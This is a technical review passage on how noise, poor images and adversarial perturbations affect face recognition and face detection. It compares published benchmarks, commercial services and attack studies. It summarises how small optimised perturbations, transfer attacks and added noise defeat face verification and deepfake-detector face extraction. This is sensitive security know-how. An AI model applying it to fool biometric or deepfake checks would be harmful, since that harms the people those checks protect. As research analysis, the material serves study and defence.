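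Identification accuracy drops much earlier than verification accuracy because the genuine photograph has to outscore every stranger in the gallery. A typical stranger scores 0 in this example, but the best of 4,248 strangers scores about 0.36 on average, and a larger gallery makes a high-scoring stranger more likely. Identification accuracy also falls to near zero instead of leveling off at 50%. In the row for 0.20, rank-1 accuracy is 6% while verification accuracy is 58% or 84%, so the drop in identification accuracy that Karahan and colleagues measured does not imply a similar drop on the pair test.

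*An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) shows how much the competing faces affect accuracy. The researchers imitated a police line-up, in which the system had to pick the right person from six faces. When the five decoys were the most similar faces in the database, ArcFace chose correctly in 82.7% of cases on real photographs with no added degradation. FaceNet, an older network, was correct in 73.1%, and guessing would give 16.7%. On computer-generated faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when the researchers replaced the closest decoys with less similar ones. Accuracy generally fell as they added noise to the search image, though they too published those values only as a graph. A noise curve for identification therefore depends on the gallery as well as the network.

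### Fixed and refitted thresholds

Grm and colleagues followed the LFW protocol, so they chose thresholds separately for each noise level. Their accuracies show how well the scores still separate genuine from impostor pairs, but do not predict the errors of a face recognition gate whose threshold was fixed on clean images.

The difference can be large. In the row for 0.30 of the invented example, the refitted accuracy is still 93.3%, while the system with the fixed threshold rejects half of all genuine pairs. At the refitted threshold of 0.15, about one impostor in 15 would pass, compared with one in 740 at the original threshold of 0.30. An operator who lowered the threshold to cope with noisy cameras would therefore make the system less secure, and a single accuracy figure would not show this because it counts false accepts and false rejects equally.

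Deployed systems normally use one threshold for all images. Holikov, Donets and colleagues (2025), who studied cosine thresholds for ArcFace, note that developers usually choose it to balance the two error rates or to hold false acceptances at a set level, and that a threshold chosen this way can perform differently on different samples of faces. A curve with a fixed threshold is more useful for predicting errors at a border gate. It is even more informative when the experimenter reports genuine and impostor pairs separately, as Carneiro and Vidal did at six noise levels in *Quantifying the impact of image degradation on Deep Learning models* (2023). They label those levels only as a "percent of noise", from 0.001 to 0.15, which makes them hard to place on a σ axis.

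Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, also fixed the threshold on clean faces. They altered 1,000 LFW images in nine ways, including Gaussian noise, at 200 strengths each. At every strength they recorded the share of altered faces that still matched the right clean image. Their procedure favours a strict threshold, so a smaller fall in similarity is enough to break a match, and the share of matches tends to drop at lower strengths.

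VGG-Face was again the most robust network overall in this study. The more surprising result came from two networks whose developers claimed to have reproduced Google's FaceNet design. One, also called FaceNet, had a reported accuracy of 99.2% on the standard LFW test, and the other, OpenFace, had 92.9%, but FaceNet failed well before OpenFace in most of the experiments. High accuracy on clean photographs was therefore a poor predictor of how well a network would handle altered ones. Richard Webster and colleagues suspect that FaceNet did worse because its developers had removed difficult images, such as silhouettes and partly hidden faces, from its training data.

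### A newer network

AlexNet, VGG-Face and GoogLeNet no longer represent the state of the field. The comparison table in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) lists ResNet-100, a much deeper convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Most entries use the ArcFace training method or a later alternative, AdaFace.

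Sarıtaş and Ekenel (2024), in *Analyzing the Effect of Combined Degradations on Face Recognition*, tested a ResNet-100 model trained with ArcFace. They set the thresholds on clean LFW pairs and kept them for all later runs. They then added Gaussian noise at σ = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, either to one image of each pair or to both, and averaged the results of five runs, each with newly generated noise. Accuracy barely changed until σ reached 64. Because the thresholds were fixed, refitting them cannot explain this stability.

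Better networks may explain only part of the difference between these results and the collapse at σ = 50 in 2016, because the earlier test was identification among thousands of people, which is far harder. Sarıtaş and Ekenel also resized the images to 112 × 112 pixels after adding the noise. If that step shrank the images, it probably averaged neighbouring pixels and weakened the noise. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, for example, halves σ, so the noise that reached the network may have been milder than the stated values of σ.

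Accuracy stayed flat over a shorter range of noise levels when the images had other faults. Sarıtaş and Ekenel combined noise with blur, reduced resolution, JPEG compression and wrong exposure. They left out combinations with more than one extreme setting, which had produced unrecognisable images and accuracies near 50%. Averaged over the remaining combinations, accuracy began to drop noticeably after σ = 16. A plausible reason is that the other faults had already lowered the similarity of genuine pairs, so less noise could push them below the threshold. The software also added noise after reducing the resolution, which may have added to the effect, because enlarging a small noisy image turns fine grain into blotches that no longer average out.

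Other recent stress tests raise the strength of blur instead of noise. Gaussian blur also has a σ, but it measures the blur's width in pixels, so its values can't be compared with those for noise. *FaceMoE* (2026) describes a network for low-resolution faces that scores 99.75% on clean LFW pairs. When one image in each pair is blurred, it scores 99.71% at σ = 1 and 76.53% at σ = 5. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (2026) degrades its search images only with blur and reduced resolution. In the examples that *TransFIRA+* (2026) gives for ArcFace, light blur changes a score for how recognisable the face is by less than 0.01, and stronger blur lowers it steadily. Little change followed by a marked decline is therefore not unique to noise.

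Karahan, Grm, Sarıtaş and their co-workers all used Gaussian noise, and none of them varied the photon scale c. The first-order conversion σ = √(b/c) gives rough Poisson equivalents for Gaussian noise levels. For a network that relies on mid-grey areas, σ = 32 corresponds to a c of about 32, and σ = 64 to a c of about 8. If the conversion holds at these strengths, the network that Sarıtaş and Ekenel tested should start to lose accuracy under Poisson noise as c falls from about 32 to 8.

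### Comparison with people

Karahan and colleagues say that people can still easily recognise the faces at the noise level where their networks' accuracy fell below 6%. Dodge and Karam say the same about objects at σ = 90, where their networks' accuracy averaged under 20%. Both claims are based on looking at example images, and neither study tested human participants on the task.

Richard Webster and colleagues ran such a test with 14 people. Each participant saw an altered photograph for 50 milliseconds, followed by a patch of coloured noise, and then chose the most similar face from three. People did well on photographs, but they had only three candidates to choose from, while the networks had to reach a fixed similarity score. The results therefore do not show a noise level σ at which people become more accurate than the networks.

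Low resolution provides a cleaner comparison. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) compares people with ArcFace at a fixed threshold of 0.356. With 10 to 30 pixels between the eyes, ArcFace was at least 95% accurate, much more accurate than the participants. At five pixels, its accuracy fell to 26.6%, below that of the participants. It wrongly rejected most genuine pairs and accepted about two thirds of the impostor pairs, so the loss of detail did not simply lower every similarity score.

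## Commercial services and real camera noise

A commercial service usually has to find the face in a photograph before comparing it with another, so its results include detection failures. Kang and colleagues excluded such failures when they tested 19 open networks on noisy photographs, because they aligned the faces before adding the noise.

### Three services on noisy pairs

Kang and colleagues also tested services from Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), iFLYTEK and Tencent on LFW-C, their version of LFW with 20 kinds of synthetic corruption at five severities. On clean photographs, the services gave a decision on every pair and were right on 99.65%, 97.99% and 99.75% of them, respectively. On noisy photographs, they often returned "No face detected" instead.

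| Service and noise | Pairs rejected | Accuracy on accepted pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy if a rejection counts as "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun, Gaussian | 89.96% | 99.17% | 9.95% | 54.9% |
| iFLYTEK, Gaussian | 71.75% | 91.65% | 25.89% | 61.8% |
| Tencent, Gaussian | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% | 73.5% |
| Aliyun, Poisson | 93.74% | 97.06% | 6.07% | 52.9% |
| iFLYTEK, Poisson | 84.76% | 88.04% | 13.41% | 55.8% |
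| Tencent, Poisson | 63.05% | 93.62% | 34.59% | 66.1% |

Nearly all of the accuracy Tencent's service lost under Gaussian noise comes from pairs on which it made no decision. Of the 6,000 pairs, the service rejected 2,932 and gave a decision on 3,068. It was right on 2,943 pairs, which is 95.94% of its decisions and 49.05% of all pairs. It was wrong on only 125, about 2% of all pairs.

Kang and colleagues count every rejection as an error, so a score of 49.05% is not comparable to the 50% expected from random guessing. The last column of the table gives the scores if rejections count as "different people" instead, assuming that half of the rejected pairs are impostor pairs, as in LFW as a whole. Tencent then reaches 73.5%, close to the weakest of the 19 open networks, whose scores on the same noise ranged from 73.1% to 93.2%.

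Aliyun's score of 99.17% on accepted pairs is weak evidence about its recognition network. The service probably accepted mostly pairs at the lowest severities, because mild noise hides fewer faces than strong noise. At severity 1, the open networks scored between 92.65% and 99.70% under Gaussian noise. Kang and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each data set, within the range each company recommends, which favours the services.

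The researchers introduce the experiment as a test of "light Gaussian noise", but the 48.9% failure rate they quote for Tencent matches the figure for all of LFW-C, where σ goes up to 0.38. The services performed far better with most other corruptions. Aliyun rejected 4.26% of pairs with motion blur and 0.54% with JPEG compression, and none of the three services rejected any pairs when the researchers changed the age, expression, pose or accessories of the faces.

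### Is a rejection a failure?

The consequences of failing to detect a face depend on how the system is used. At a border gate, a traveller whose face the system cannot find goes to an officer, so no impostor gets through. At Tencent's rejection rate, almost half of all travellers would have to queue for that check. A payment app without another way to log in would lock its customer out. In a search of surveillance footage for a wanted person, the system would miss the person if it failed to detect their face, and the operator might never find out.

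Unlike a wrong "different people" decision, a rejection at least alerts the operator to a problem with the image, so they can take another. Accuracy on all pairs does not distinguish between these outcomes, so rejections and wrong decisions are best reported separately.

The tests probably date from late 2024, since Kang and colleagues accessed the noise software on 21 November of that year. Companies replace the models behind their services, so the rejection rates may not apply to the versions in use in 2026. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) reports that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii updated theirs within a year of a critical audit of gender classification.

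### Detectors under noise

Between 19 and 29 May 2021, Dooley and colleagues tested only the face detection services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They submitted 66,662 photographs, each in a clean version and 75 corrupted versions (15 kinds of corruption at five severities). They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in a corrupted version than in the clean one. Averaged over all corruptions, every service had an error rate of at least 7% on every data set.

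Noise was among the hardest corruptions for Microsoft's service, while Google's handled it better than either competitor. Dooley and colleagues suspect that Google removes noise before detecting faces, but they had no access to the software. If they are right, a service can avoid a rejection rate like Aliyun's by removing noise first.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that added three open detectors, measured how closely the boxes drawn around faces in corrupted images matched those on the clean images. On Adience, a collection of cropped faces, five of the six systems did worst on noise. Google's service was again the exception and did worst on artificial snow.

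Neither study reports how detection changes with σ. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, did measure this, for Dlib, an open-source program that finds faces. They added Gaussian noise to frames from real and manipulated videos and recorded how often Dlib found no face:

| σ | Frames from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | Frames from four FaceForensics++ data sets |
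|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | about 10% |
| 0.4 | nearly 100% | about 85% |

Cao and Gong suspect that the FaceForensics++ videos did better because the dataset's creators chose videos whose faces were easy to extract. A detector's noise tolerance therefore depends heavily on the test images. The true failure rates may be higher than reported, because the researchers counted any detected region as a success, even if it contained no face.

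Their σ is hard to compare with the severity levels of LFW-C because they do not state the pixel scale for this test. On a scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.4 would be slightly stronger than severity 5. On a scale from −1 to 1, which they use for the extracted faces, it would equal 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, between severities 3 and 4. They also write that people can hardly notice the noise at σ = 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with either scale.

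Cao and Gong treat the noise as an attack. Software that looks for fake faces has to extract the face first, so someone who adds enough noise to a fake video can prevent the software from extracting a face to check. The attacker doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the network.

Even when a detector finds a face, it may misjudge the position of the eyes and mouth, and the alignment step then produces a slightly shifted or rotated image. Saadabadi, Malakshan and colleagues, in *ARoFace* (2024), imitated such errors with small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Two ResNet-100 networks lost little accuracy on high-quality faces, but on low-quality faces the share of genuine pairs accepted fell by more than 50% at a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in 100,000. The low quality came mainly from conditions such as distance rather than from added noise, but noise that disturbs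 the detector could cause the same problem. Training on deliberately misaligned faces raised an ArcFace network's rank-1 accuracy on TinyFace, a set of very small faces, from 63.81% to 67.54%.

### From the sensor to the finished photograph

LFW-C applies either Gaussian or Poisson noise, but a camera sensor produces both at once. The usual model adds them:

x' = Poisson(c·x)/c + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²).

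The noise from the light and the noise from the electronics are independent, so their variances add:

Var(x') = x/c + σ².

Suppose the electronics add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of three electrons, and each detected photon releases one electron. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average has a total standard deviation of √(10,000 + 9), or about 100, and the electronics contribute almost nothing. A pixel that collects four photons on average has a standard deviation of √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, and most of that comes from the electronics. Gaussian noise therefore exceeds Poisson noise only in the darkest parts of an image.

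This model describes the raw sensor data. The camera then processes the data in several steps, and each one alters the noise.

Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel. The camera fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step known as demosaicing. If it averages two neighbours that have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the new value has a lower standard deviation, σ/√2, but a correlation of 0.71 with the noise in each neighbour. This correlation turns independent grain into small coloured blotches.

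The camera also brightens dark tones, because a photograph with raw sensor values would look too dark on a screen. A common approximation is to raise each value to the power 1/2.2. The curve is steep for dark tones and flat for bright ones, so it amplifies noise in the shadows and reduces it in the highlights. For Poisson noise with c = 60, the slope of the curve gives roughly these values:

| Sensor value x | Standard deviation on the sensor | Slope of the curve | Standard deviation afterwards |
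|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 2.33 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.66 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.48 | 0.059 |

The noise is now about equally strong at all three brightness levels, which is closer to the benchmarks' Gaussian noise than to their Poisson noise. Benchmarks apply the Poisson formula to finished photographs, in which the camera has already brightened the dark tones, so they add too much noise to bright areas and too little to dark ones. Their "Poisson noise" results are valid for that formula but don't show how photon noise from a real camera affects a network.

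Denoising software then removes some of the noise, along with some fine facial detail. JPEG compression discards more of that detail and can leave errors that extend across 8 × 8 pixel blocks.

Correlation changes the calculation behind the √d rule, which assumed independent noise. The variance of a linear score becomes

Var(g·η) = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ Cov(ηᵢ, ηⱼ).

If all four pixels in each 2 × 2 block receive the same noise value and the gradient is constant within each block, the standard deviation of the score is twice what independent noise of the same σ would cause. If the gradient's entries within each block sum to zero, the noise has no effect. Blotchy noise, which neighbouring pixels share, should therefore do more damage than independent noise to a network that relies on coarse features, and less to one that relies on fine texture. Shrinking the image to 112 × 112 pixels also removes less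 of the blotchy noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels does little to reduce noise they share.

*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) compares ways of simulating noise to train software that brightens dark photographs. The software suppressed noise better when it was trained with noise added to raw data than with noise added to finished images.

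### Faces in low light

DARK FACE, a data set of real night photographs, contains the full mixture of sensor noise and camera processing. *UG2+ Track 2* (2019) reports that the researchers took the pictures on busy streets around Beijing with two Sony cameras and shrank them from about 6,000 × 4,000 to 1080 × 720 pixels. If each new pixel is the average of about 31 old ones, shrinking alone would cut noise that is independent between pixels by a factor of 5.6. The images still show "intensive noise", which suggests that the original noise was very strong, correlated between pixels, or both.

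DARK FACE tests face detection, not recognition. It can't isolate the effect of noise because its photographs are also underexposed and some faces measure only 1 × 2 pixels, which is too small for any system to recognise even without noise.

The 2021 test of commercial detectors has a similar limitation. In one data set with lighting ratings, Dooley and colleagues found that detection errors on corrupted images were 60% more likely for dimly lit people. This figure covers all 15 corruptions, including blur and weather, so noise may account for only part of the difference.

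The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested the robustness of face recognition since the early 2000s. Researchers often group the difficulties in such tests into pose, illumination and expression. Results for poor illumination combine the effects of noise, low contrast and deep shadows, so they don't give an error rate for noise alone.

Simulation can separate noise from these other effects. *LenslessFace* (2024) describes a face verification system whose camera has no lens and records a pattern that people cannot recognise as a face. The researchers trained it with simulated camera noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which means that the signal is about 32 times as strong as the noise. They then varied only the noise level, on a version of LFW:

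| Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal relative to noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 100 times | 96.68% |
| 35 dB | 56 times | 96.62% |
| 30 dB | 32 times | 96.78% |
| 25 dB | 18 times | 96.03% |
| 20 dB | 10 times | 94.20% |

Accuracy stays flat at first and then declines, as it did in the experiments with Gaussian noise. When the researchers optimised the network for 20 decibels, accuracy at that level rose to 96.02%, so most of the loss came from a mismatch with the training conditions rather than from noise destroying information. The exact values do not apply to ordinary cameras, because a lensless camera spreads the light from each point of the face over many pixels.

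### False matches between poor images

Poor images can cause false matches as well as rejections. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that the embeddings of different people's degraded photographs drift towards each other.

The researchers took 10,000 faces from a training set and degraded a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation, distortion or occlusion. They then grouped similar embeddings, which would ideally produce one group per person. Instead, the unrecognisable faces formed a group more than a hundred times as large as any other. Blurred and partly covered faces ended up together in it although they look nothing alike. The same thing happened with images that were naturally of poor quality, taken from the face detection data set WIDERFace.

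The average cosine distance within such groups was between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the data set, or similarities of 0.57 to 0.68. The match threshold of the public ArcFace network is a similarity of 0.28. Thresholds differ between networks, but a similarity of 0.6 between strangers would be a false match in most systems. This could also explain why ArcFace accepted about two thirds of the impostor pairs in the earlier experiment, where faces had only five pixels between the eyes.

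Deng and colleagues use the centre of the large group, f_UI, to score how recognisable a face is:

e = 1 − f_UI·f(x),

where both embeddings have unit length. If e is below 0.60 for either image, the system answers "unsure", which the researchers counted as "different people" in their test. With the threshold set to accept one impostor pair in 100,000, the share of genuine pairs rejected fell from 45.40% to 18.85%.

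Refusing to compare some images leads to fewer rejections, probably because high-scoring impostor pairs force the operator to set a strict threshold. If many of those pairs consist of unrecognisable faces, removing them allows a lower threshold, and more genuine pairs pass. Rejecting the right images can therefore improve both security and convenience, but a detector that misses half of all faces does not do this.

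Deng and colleagues found the effect across blur, occlusion and poor lighting. They did not test Gaussian or Poisson noise, but strong noise may well produce it too. We cannot tell from the LFW-C accuracies, which do not show false matches separately. A border gate has some protection because it compares the live image with a good passport photograph, which lies far from the group of unrecognisable faces. The risk is greater when both images are poor, as when police compare faces from two surveillance cameras, or when someone enrols with a noisy photograph that later resembles other noisy faces.

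## Random noise and adversarial perturbations tested on the same face networks

For a nearly linear network, theory predicts that a random noise vector has to be about 80 to several hundred times as long as an optimised perturbation to do comparable damage. To check this on a face network, a researcher has to apply noise and perturbations of controlled size to the same photographs.

### What a fair comparison needs

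The noise and the adversarial perturbation should be the same size in the image that reaches the network, so the researcher has to measure the noise after clipping. One way is to compute the perturbation, add noise to a second copy of the photograph, clip it, measure its distance from the original, and adjust σ until that distance matches the size of the perturbation. When noise is strong, clipping makes the actual change noticeably smaller than the nominal σ. At σ = 0.38, the root-mean-square change after clipping is about 0.32 in a mid-grey pixel and 0.27 in a black one.

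The comparison also depends on which norm is used to match the noise to the attack. If an attack changes each of the 37,632 values in a 112 × 112 image by exactly 8 on the 0–255 scale, Gaussian noise of the same L2 length has σ = 8, but its largest single change will be around 34. Keeping the largest change at 8 would require lowering σ to about 1.9, which leaves the noise with less than a quarter of the attack's L2 length. A control that keeps the size of every change in the adversarial perturbation but randomizes its sign avoids this choice, because both norms stay the same apart from clipping.

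The noise and adversarial tests should use the same pairs of face images, because a pair that scores just above the match threshold can fail after a very small change. Both tests should also use the same threshold, set on clean images, and alter the same image in each pair. An attacker usually controls only one image, so adding noise to both would also move an embedding that the attack usually leaves unchanged.

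Finally, a noise test needs many random draws. A study should report both the average result, which predicts how a noisy camera will affect the system, and the worst, which shows what someone could achieve with a crude attack that tries random patterns until one works. In the linear model, the worst of 100 draws typically shifts the score by about 2.5 standard deviations, and the worst of 10,000 by about 3.9. An optimised perturbation of the same L2 length shifts it by 194 standard deviations.

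### Bit-flip noise and learned perturbations on VGG-Face

In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Goswami, Ratha and colleagues tested simple distortions and learned perturbations on VGG-Face. They concluded that the simple distortions reduced accuracy by about as much as the learned perturbations.

The researchers made random noise by flipping binary digits in randomly chosen pixels, rather than by adding Gaussian or Poisson noise. A computer stores each brightness value as eight binary digits, and the first three are worth 128, 64 and 32. Each flip changed one of these three digits, so a value of 100 could become 228, 36 or 68. The same pixel could be chosen again for a different digit, and unchosen pixels kept their original values.

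The researchers used frontal photographs from two databases. The Point and Shoot Challenge (PaSC) supplied 4,688 images of 293 people, and the Multiple Encounters Dataset (MEDS) supplied 858 images of 518 people. They distorted a random half of the images in each database and compared the faces again. They report the genuine accept rate, which is the share of same-person pairs the system accepts when its threshold lets through 1% of different-person pairs.

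| System | MEDS, clean | MEDS, bit flips | PaSC, clean | PaSC, bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial program | 24.1% | 14.5% | 40.3% | 19.1% |
| OpenFace | 66.7% | 43.8% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| VGG-Face | 78.4% | 45.0% | 54.3% | 1.3% |
| LightCNN | 89.3% | 71.5% | 60.1% | 29.5% |
| L-CSSE | 89.1% | 83.4% | 61.2% | 36.9% |

Goswami and colleagues write that the deep networks lost more accuracy than the commercial program, which they describe as not based on deep learning. Most of the networks' drops were larger in percentage points, but the networks also started with higher accuracy. On PaSC, the commercial program kept 47% of its original accept rate, while LightCNN kept 49% and L-CSSE kept 60%.

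VGG-Face's fall from 54.3% to 1.3% must come partly from a higher threshold, not only from noisy genuine pairs. The researchers distorted half the images at random, so about a quarter of the genuine pairs still consisted of two clean photographs. At the original threshold, VGG-Face would have accepted about 54.3% of those pairs, enough for an overall rate of nearly 14%.

The likely reason is that VGG-Face gave high scores to pairs of noisy images of different people. About a quarter of the impostor pairs consisted of two noisy images. If 4% of those scored above almost every genuine pair, they would reach the 1% limit on false accepts by themselves. The operator would then have to raise the threshold, which would reject people whose photographs were clean. This fits the earlier finding that the embeddings of different people's unrecognisable faces lie close together.

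The learned perturbations came from two methods. DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces and looks for the smallest change to an image that crosses one of them. The universal method computes a single pattern that changes a network's output on many images. Goswami and colleagues show the results for VGG-Face on PaSC in a bar chart and call the drops equivalent to those from the simple distortions.

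However, they did not match the sizes. They state neither the share of digits they flipped nor the length of the learned perturbations. If they flipped each of the three digits in a share φ of the values, the root-mean-square change would be about

√(φ·(128² + 64² + 32²)) ≈ 147·√φ,

which is roughly 15 on the 0–255 scale for φ = 1%. Even one flip of the first digit, in a single colour value of a 112 × 112 image, gives a root-mean-square change of 0.66. Optimised perturbations of about that size defeat many face networks.

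The researchers call the learned perturbations "near imperceptible", whereas a standard face detector found only about 60% of the faces with simple distortions. If a barely visible change lowers accuracy as much as flipped bits and black grid lines do, it is far more effective for its size.

DeepFool was also designed for classification rather than verification. It stops once a photograph gets a different class label, while an attack on verification would keep lowering the similarity between two photographs until the perturbation reached its size limit. On MEDS, the learned perturbations had little effect, but bit flips lowered VGG-Face's performance by 33.4 percentage points. The small effect of the learned perturbations is therefore weak evidence that the network could resist an optimised attack on those images.

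Some performance drops reported in the paper's text don't match its table. In discussing PaSC, the text gives a loss of 28.1 points for VGG-Face under grid lines, but the table shows a fall from 54.3% to 3.2%, or 51.1 points. The 28.1 figure matches the MEDS results. For bit flips, the text gives a loss of about 29 points for both OpenFace and VGG-Face. The table confirms this for OpenFace but shows a 53-point loss for VGG-Face, the network on which the comparison depends.

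### How small an optimised perturbation can be

Yang and colleagues ran dodging and impersonation attacks on 15 ordinarily trained networks, using image pairs from LFW. They altered one image in each pair and looked for the smallest optimised perturbation that changed each decision.

They used the one-step fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, the momentum iterative method and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they adapted to face verification. For dodging, the last of these minimises

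‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·max(t − d(x′, r), 0),

where x′ is the altered image, d(x′, r) is the squared distance between its embedding and that of the reference photograph r, t is the match threshold for that distance, and c is a weight. The first term keeps the change small. The second penalises the attacker as long as the pair still matches and vanishes once it doesn't. The two iterative methods ran for 20 steps and Carlini–Wagner for 100.

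The networks accept images of different sizes, so Yang and colleagues divide the L2 norm by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. This gives the root-mean-square change per value, which σ also measures for Gaussian noise before clipping. Their results can therefore be compared directly with a σ on the 0–255 scale. Yang and colleagues do not state the scale for these results, but some of their L∞ values exceed 10, which would be impossible on a 0–1 scale.

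The median smallest perturbations for the public ArcFace network are:

| Attack | L2 (root mean square), dodging | L2 (root mean square), impersonation | L∞, dodging | L∞, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Basic iterative | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.79 | 0.64 | – | – |

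Half of genuine pairs thus fail after a root-mean-square change of 0.79, less than one step on the 0–255 scale. This change has an L2 norm of 0.60 on the 0–1 scale. The hypothetical genuine pair in the earlier calculation was 0.61 from the boundary, which is realistic for this network.

Across the 15 networks, the Carlini–Wagner medians range from 0.54 to 0.85 for dodging and from 0.39 to 0.71 for impersonation. The true minimum may be lower, because an attack can miss a smaller perturbation that works. But an attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file might need a slightly larger perturbation, because the file stores whole numbers and rounding would erase every change smaller than half a step.

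The ratio between the L∞ and L2 results also shows how evenly the gradient is spread over the image. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the L∞ value would be about 1.25 times the root-mean-square value. For ArcFace and the basic iterative method, it is 1.84 times, so the gradient is more concentrated than the earlier calculation assumed, perhaps in the middle of the face. A sign perturbation would then shift the score by about 105 times the standard deviation caused by noise with the same L2 norm, instead of 155 times. The factor for the L2 attack remains 194 because that attack changes pixels more where the gradient is larger.

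Yang and colleagues write that impersonation is harder than dodging, but their Carlini–Wagner results show the opposite for every one of the 15 networks except FaceNet. Low match thresholds may partly explain this. ArcFace's threshold is a similarity of 0.28, so an impostor pair that starts near zero has to gain only about 0.28 to be accepted, and a typical genuine pair may have to lose more than that to be rejected. The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because AM-IR has the strictest one, 0.46, and impersonation still takes a smaller change there (0.49) than dodging does (0.74).

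High accuracy on clean photographs gave little protection against attack. Small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were generally easier to attack than large ones, and the researchers found that a network's architecture affected its resistance more than its training loss did. Still, a dodging attack on the most resistant of the 15 networks required a perturbation only 1.6 times as large as for the least resistant.

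### Attacks without access to the gradients

In those tests, the attacker had the network's parameters. Yang and colleagues also attacked services from Microsoft and Tencent with perturbations computed on ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace. They had found that different face networks concentrate on different parts of the same face, which makes a perturbation for one network less effective on another. To counter this, they covered four small squares at randomly chosen facial landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, at every step of the attack, so that the perturbation could not rely on any single feature.

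Microsoft's service, which was 98.8% accurate on clean pairs, gave the wrong answer for 76.7% of the dodging attacks and 65.0% of the impersonation attacks. Tencent's service resisted the attacks better, but the researchers still did not consider it reliable enough for security-critical use.

Their other transfer tests capped the perturbation at ε = 8 in the L∞ norm, so the root-mean-square change was at most 8. That is about ten times the change a white-box attack on ArcFace needed, but less than half that of the mildest Gaussian noise Kang and colleagues used. Neither study tested the services with random noise of this size, so the success rates against Microsoft have no direct baseline.

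### Setting the attacks beside the noise benchmark

Kang and colleagues write that they followed Yang and colleagues' set-up. Fifteen of their networks match the earlier ones in architecture, training loss, number of parameters and clean accuracy, so the two groups probably tested the same trained networks. This allows a comparison of the attacks with noise, although no one tested both in one experiment.

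Comparing random noise with adversarial perturbations requires finding the strength at which each causes the same loss of accuracy. At the median dodging perturbation, half of the genuine pairs fail, which lowers accuracy on the balanced LFW test to about 75% if the impostor pairs are unaffected. The matching level of Gaussian noise is the one that also lowers accuracy to about 75%.

Kang and colleagues report each network's accuracy on LFW-C as an average over the five severities. These averages give a lower limit on the Gaussian noise needed to reduce ArcFace's accuracy to 75%. ArcFace averages 93.21% under Gaussian noise, so its error rates at the five severities add up to 5 × 6.79, or about 34 percentage points. If stronger noise never improves accuracy, the error at severity 5 is at least as large as the error at severity 4, so the error at severity 4 is at most half of 34, or 17%. ArcFace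 is therefore at least 83% accurate at severity 4 (σ = 66.3), and reducing its accuracy to 75% requires stronger noise.

The same reasoning gives these limits for other networks:

| Network | Median dodging perturbation | Gaussian σ with accuracy still above 75% | Ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.54 | 45.9 | 85 |
| ArcFace | 0.79 | 66.3 | 84 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.85 | 45.9 | 54 |
| ResNet50 | 0.79 | 30.6 | 39 |
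| SphereFace | 0.56 | 20.4 | 36 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.62 | 20.4 | 33 |

Both sizes are root-mean-square changes on the 0–255 scale. For SphereFace, the σ comes from the lowest severity-1 accuracy among the open networks, 92.65%. Over all 15 networks, the lower limits range from 33 to 85. At these strengths, clipping reduces the noise's root-mean-square size by at most about 29%, and it reaches that maximum only in pixels that are fully black or white. Even if every pixel were fully black or white, the lower limits would range from 23 to 60.

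ArcFace gave a similar result with Poisson noise. Its accuracy averaged 93.02%, which implies at least 82% at a photon scale of c = 5. On a mid-grey image, noise at that scale has a root-mean-square size of about 81 before clipping, roughly 100 times that of the dodging perturbation.

For SphereFace, the averages also give an upper limit on the noise level at which accuracy falls below 75%. Its errors across the five severities of Gaussian noise add up to about 134 percentage points. If accuracy never drops below 50%, severity 5 contributes at most 50 of these points, and severity 1 contributes at most about 7. That leaves at least 77 points for severities 2 to 4, so the error at severity 4, the largest of the three, must be at least 25.7%. SphereFace's accuracy therefore falls below 75% somewhere between σ = 20.4 and σ = 66.3, which is 36 to 118 times the size of the optimised perturbation.

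The linear formula predicts a 25% error rate when the noise is about 288 times as large as the distance to the boundary, so noise damaged SphereFace considerably more than predicted. Strong noise would have this effect if it lowered the average similarity of genuine pairs as well as spreading the scores. Optimised perturbations keep a large advantage over random noise, but the √d rule overstates it when the noise is strong enough to cause many errors.

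Networks that tolerate noise also tend to need larger dodging perturbations. The rank correlation between the Gaussian averages and the Carlini–Wagner medians is about 0.59, where 1 means the same order in both tests. FaceNet lowers the correlation most, because it is the easiest of the 15 networks to attack but the fourth best under noise. Without it, the correlation is about 0.80. For impersonation, the correlation across all 15 networks is only about 0.43.

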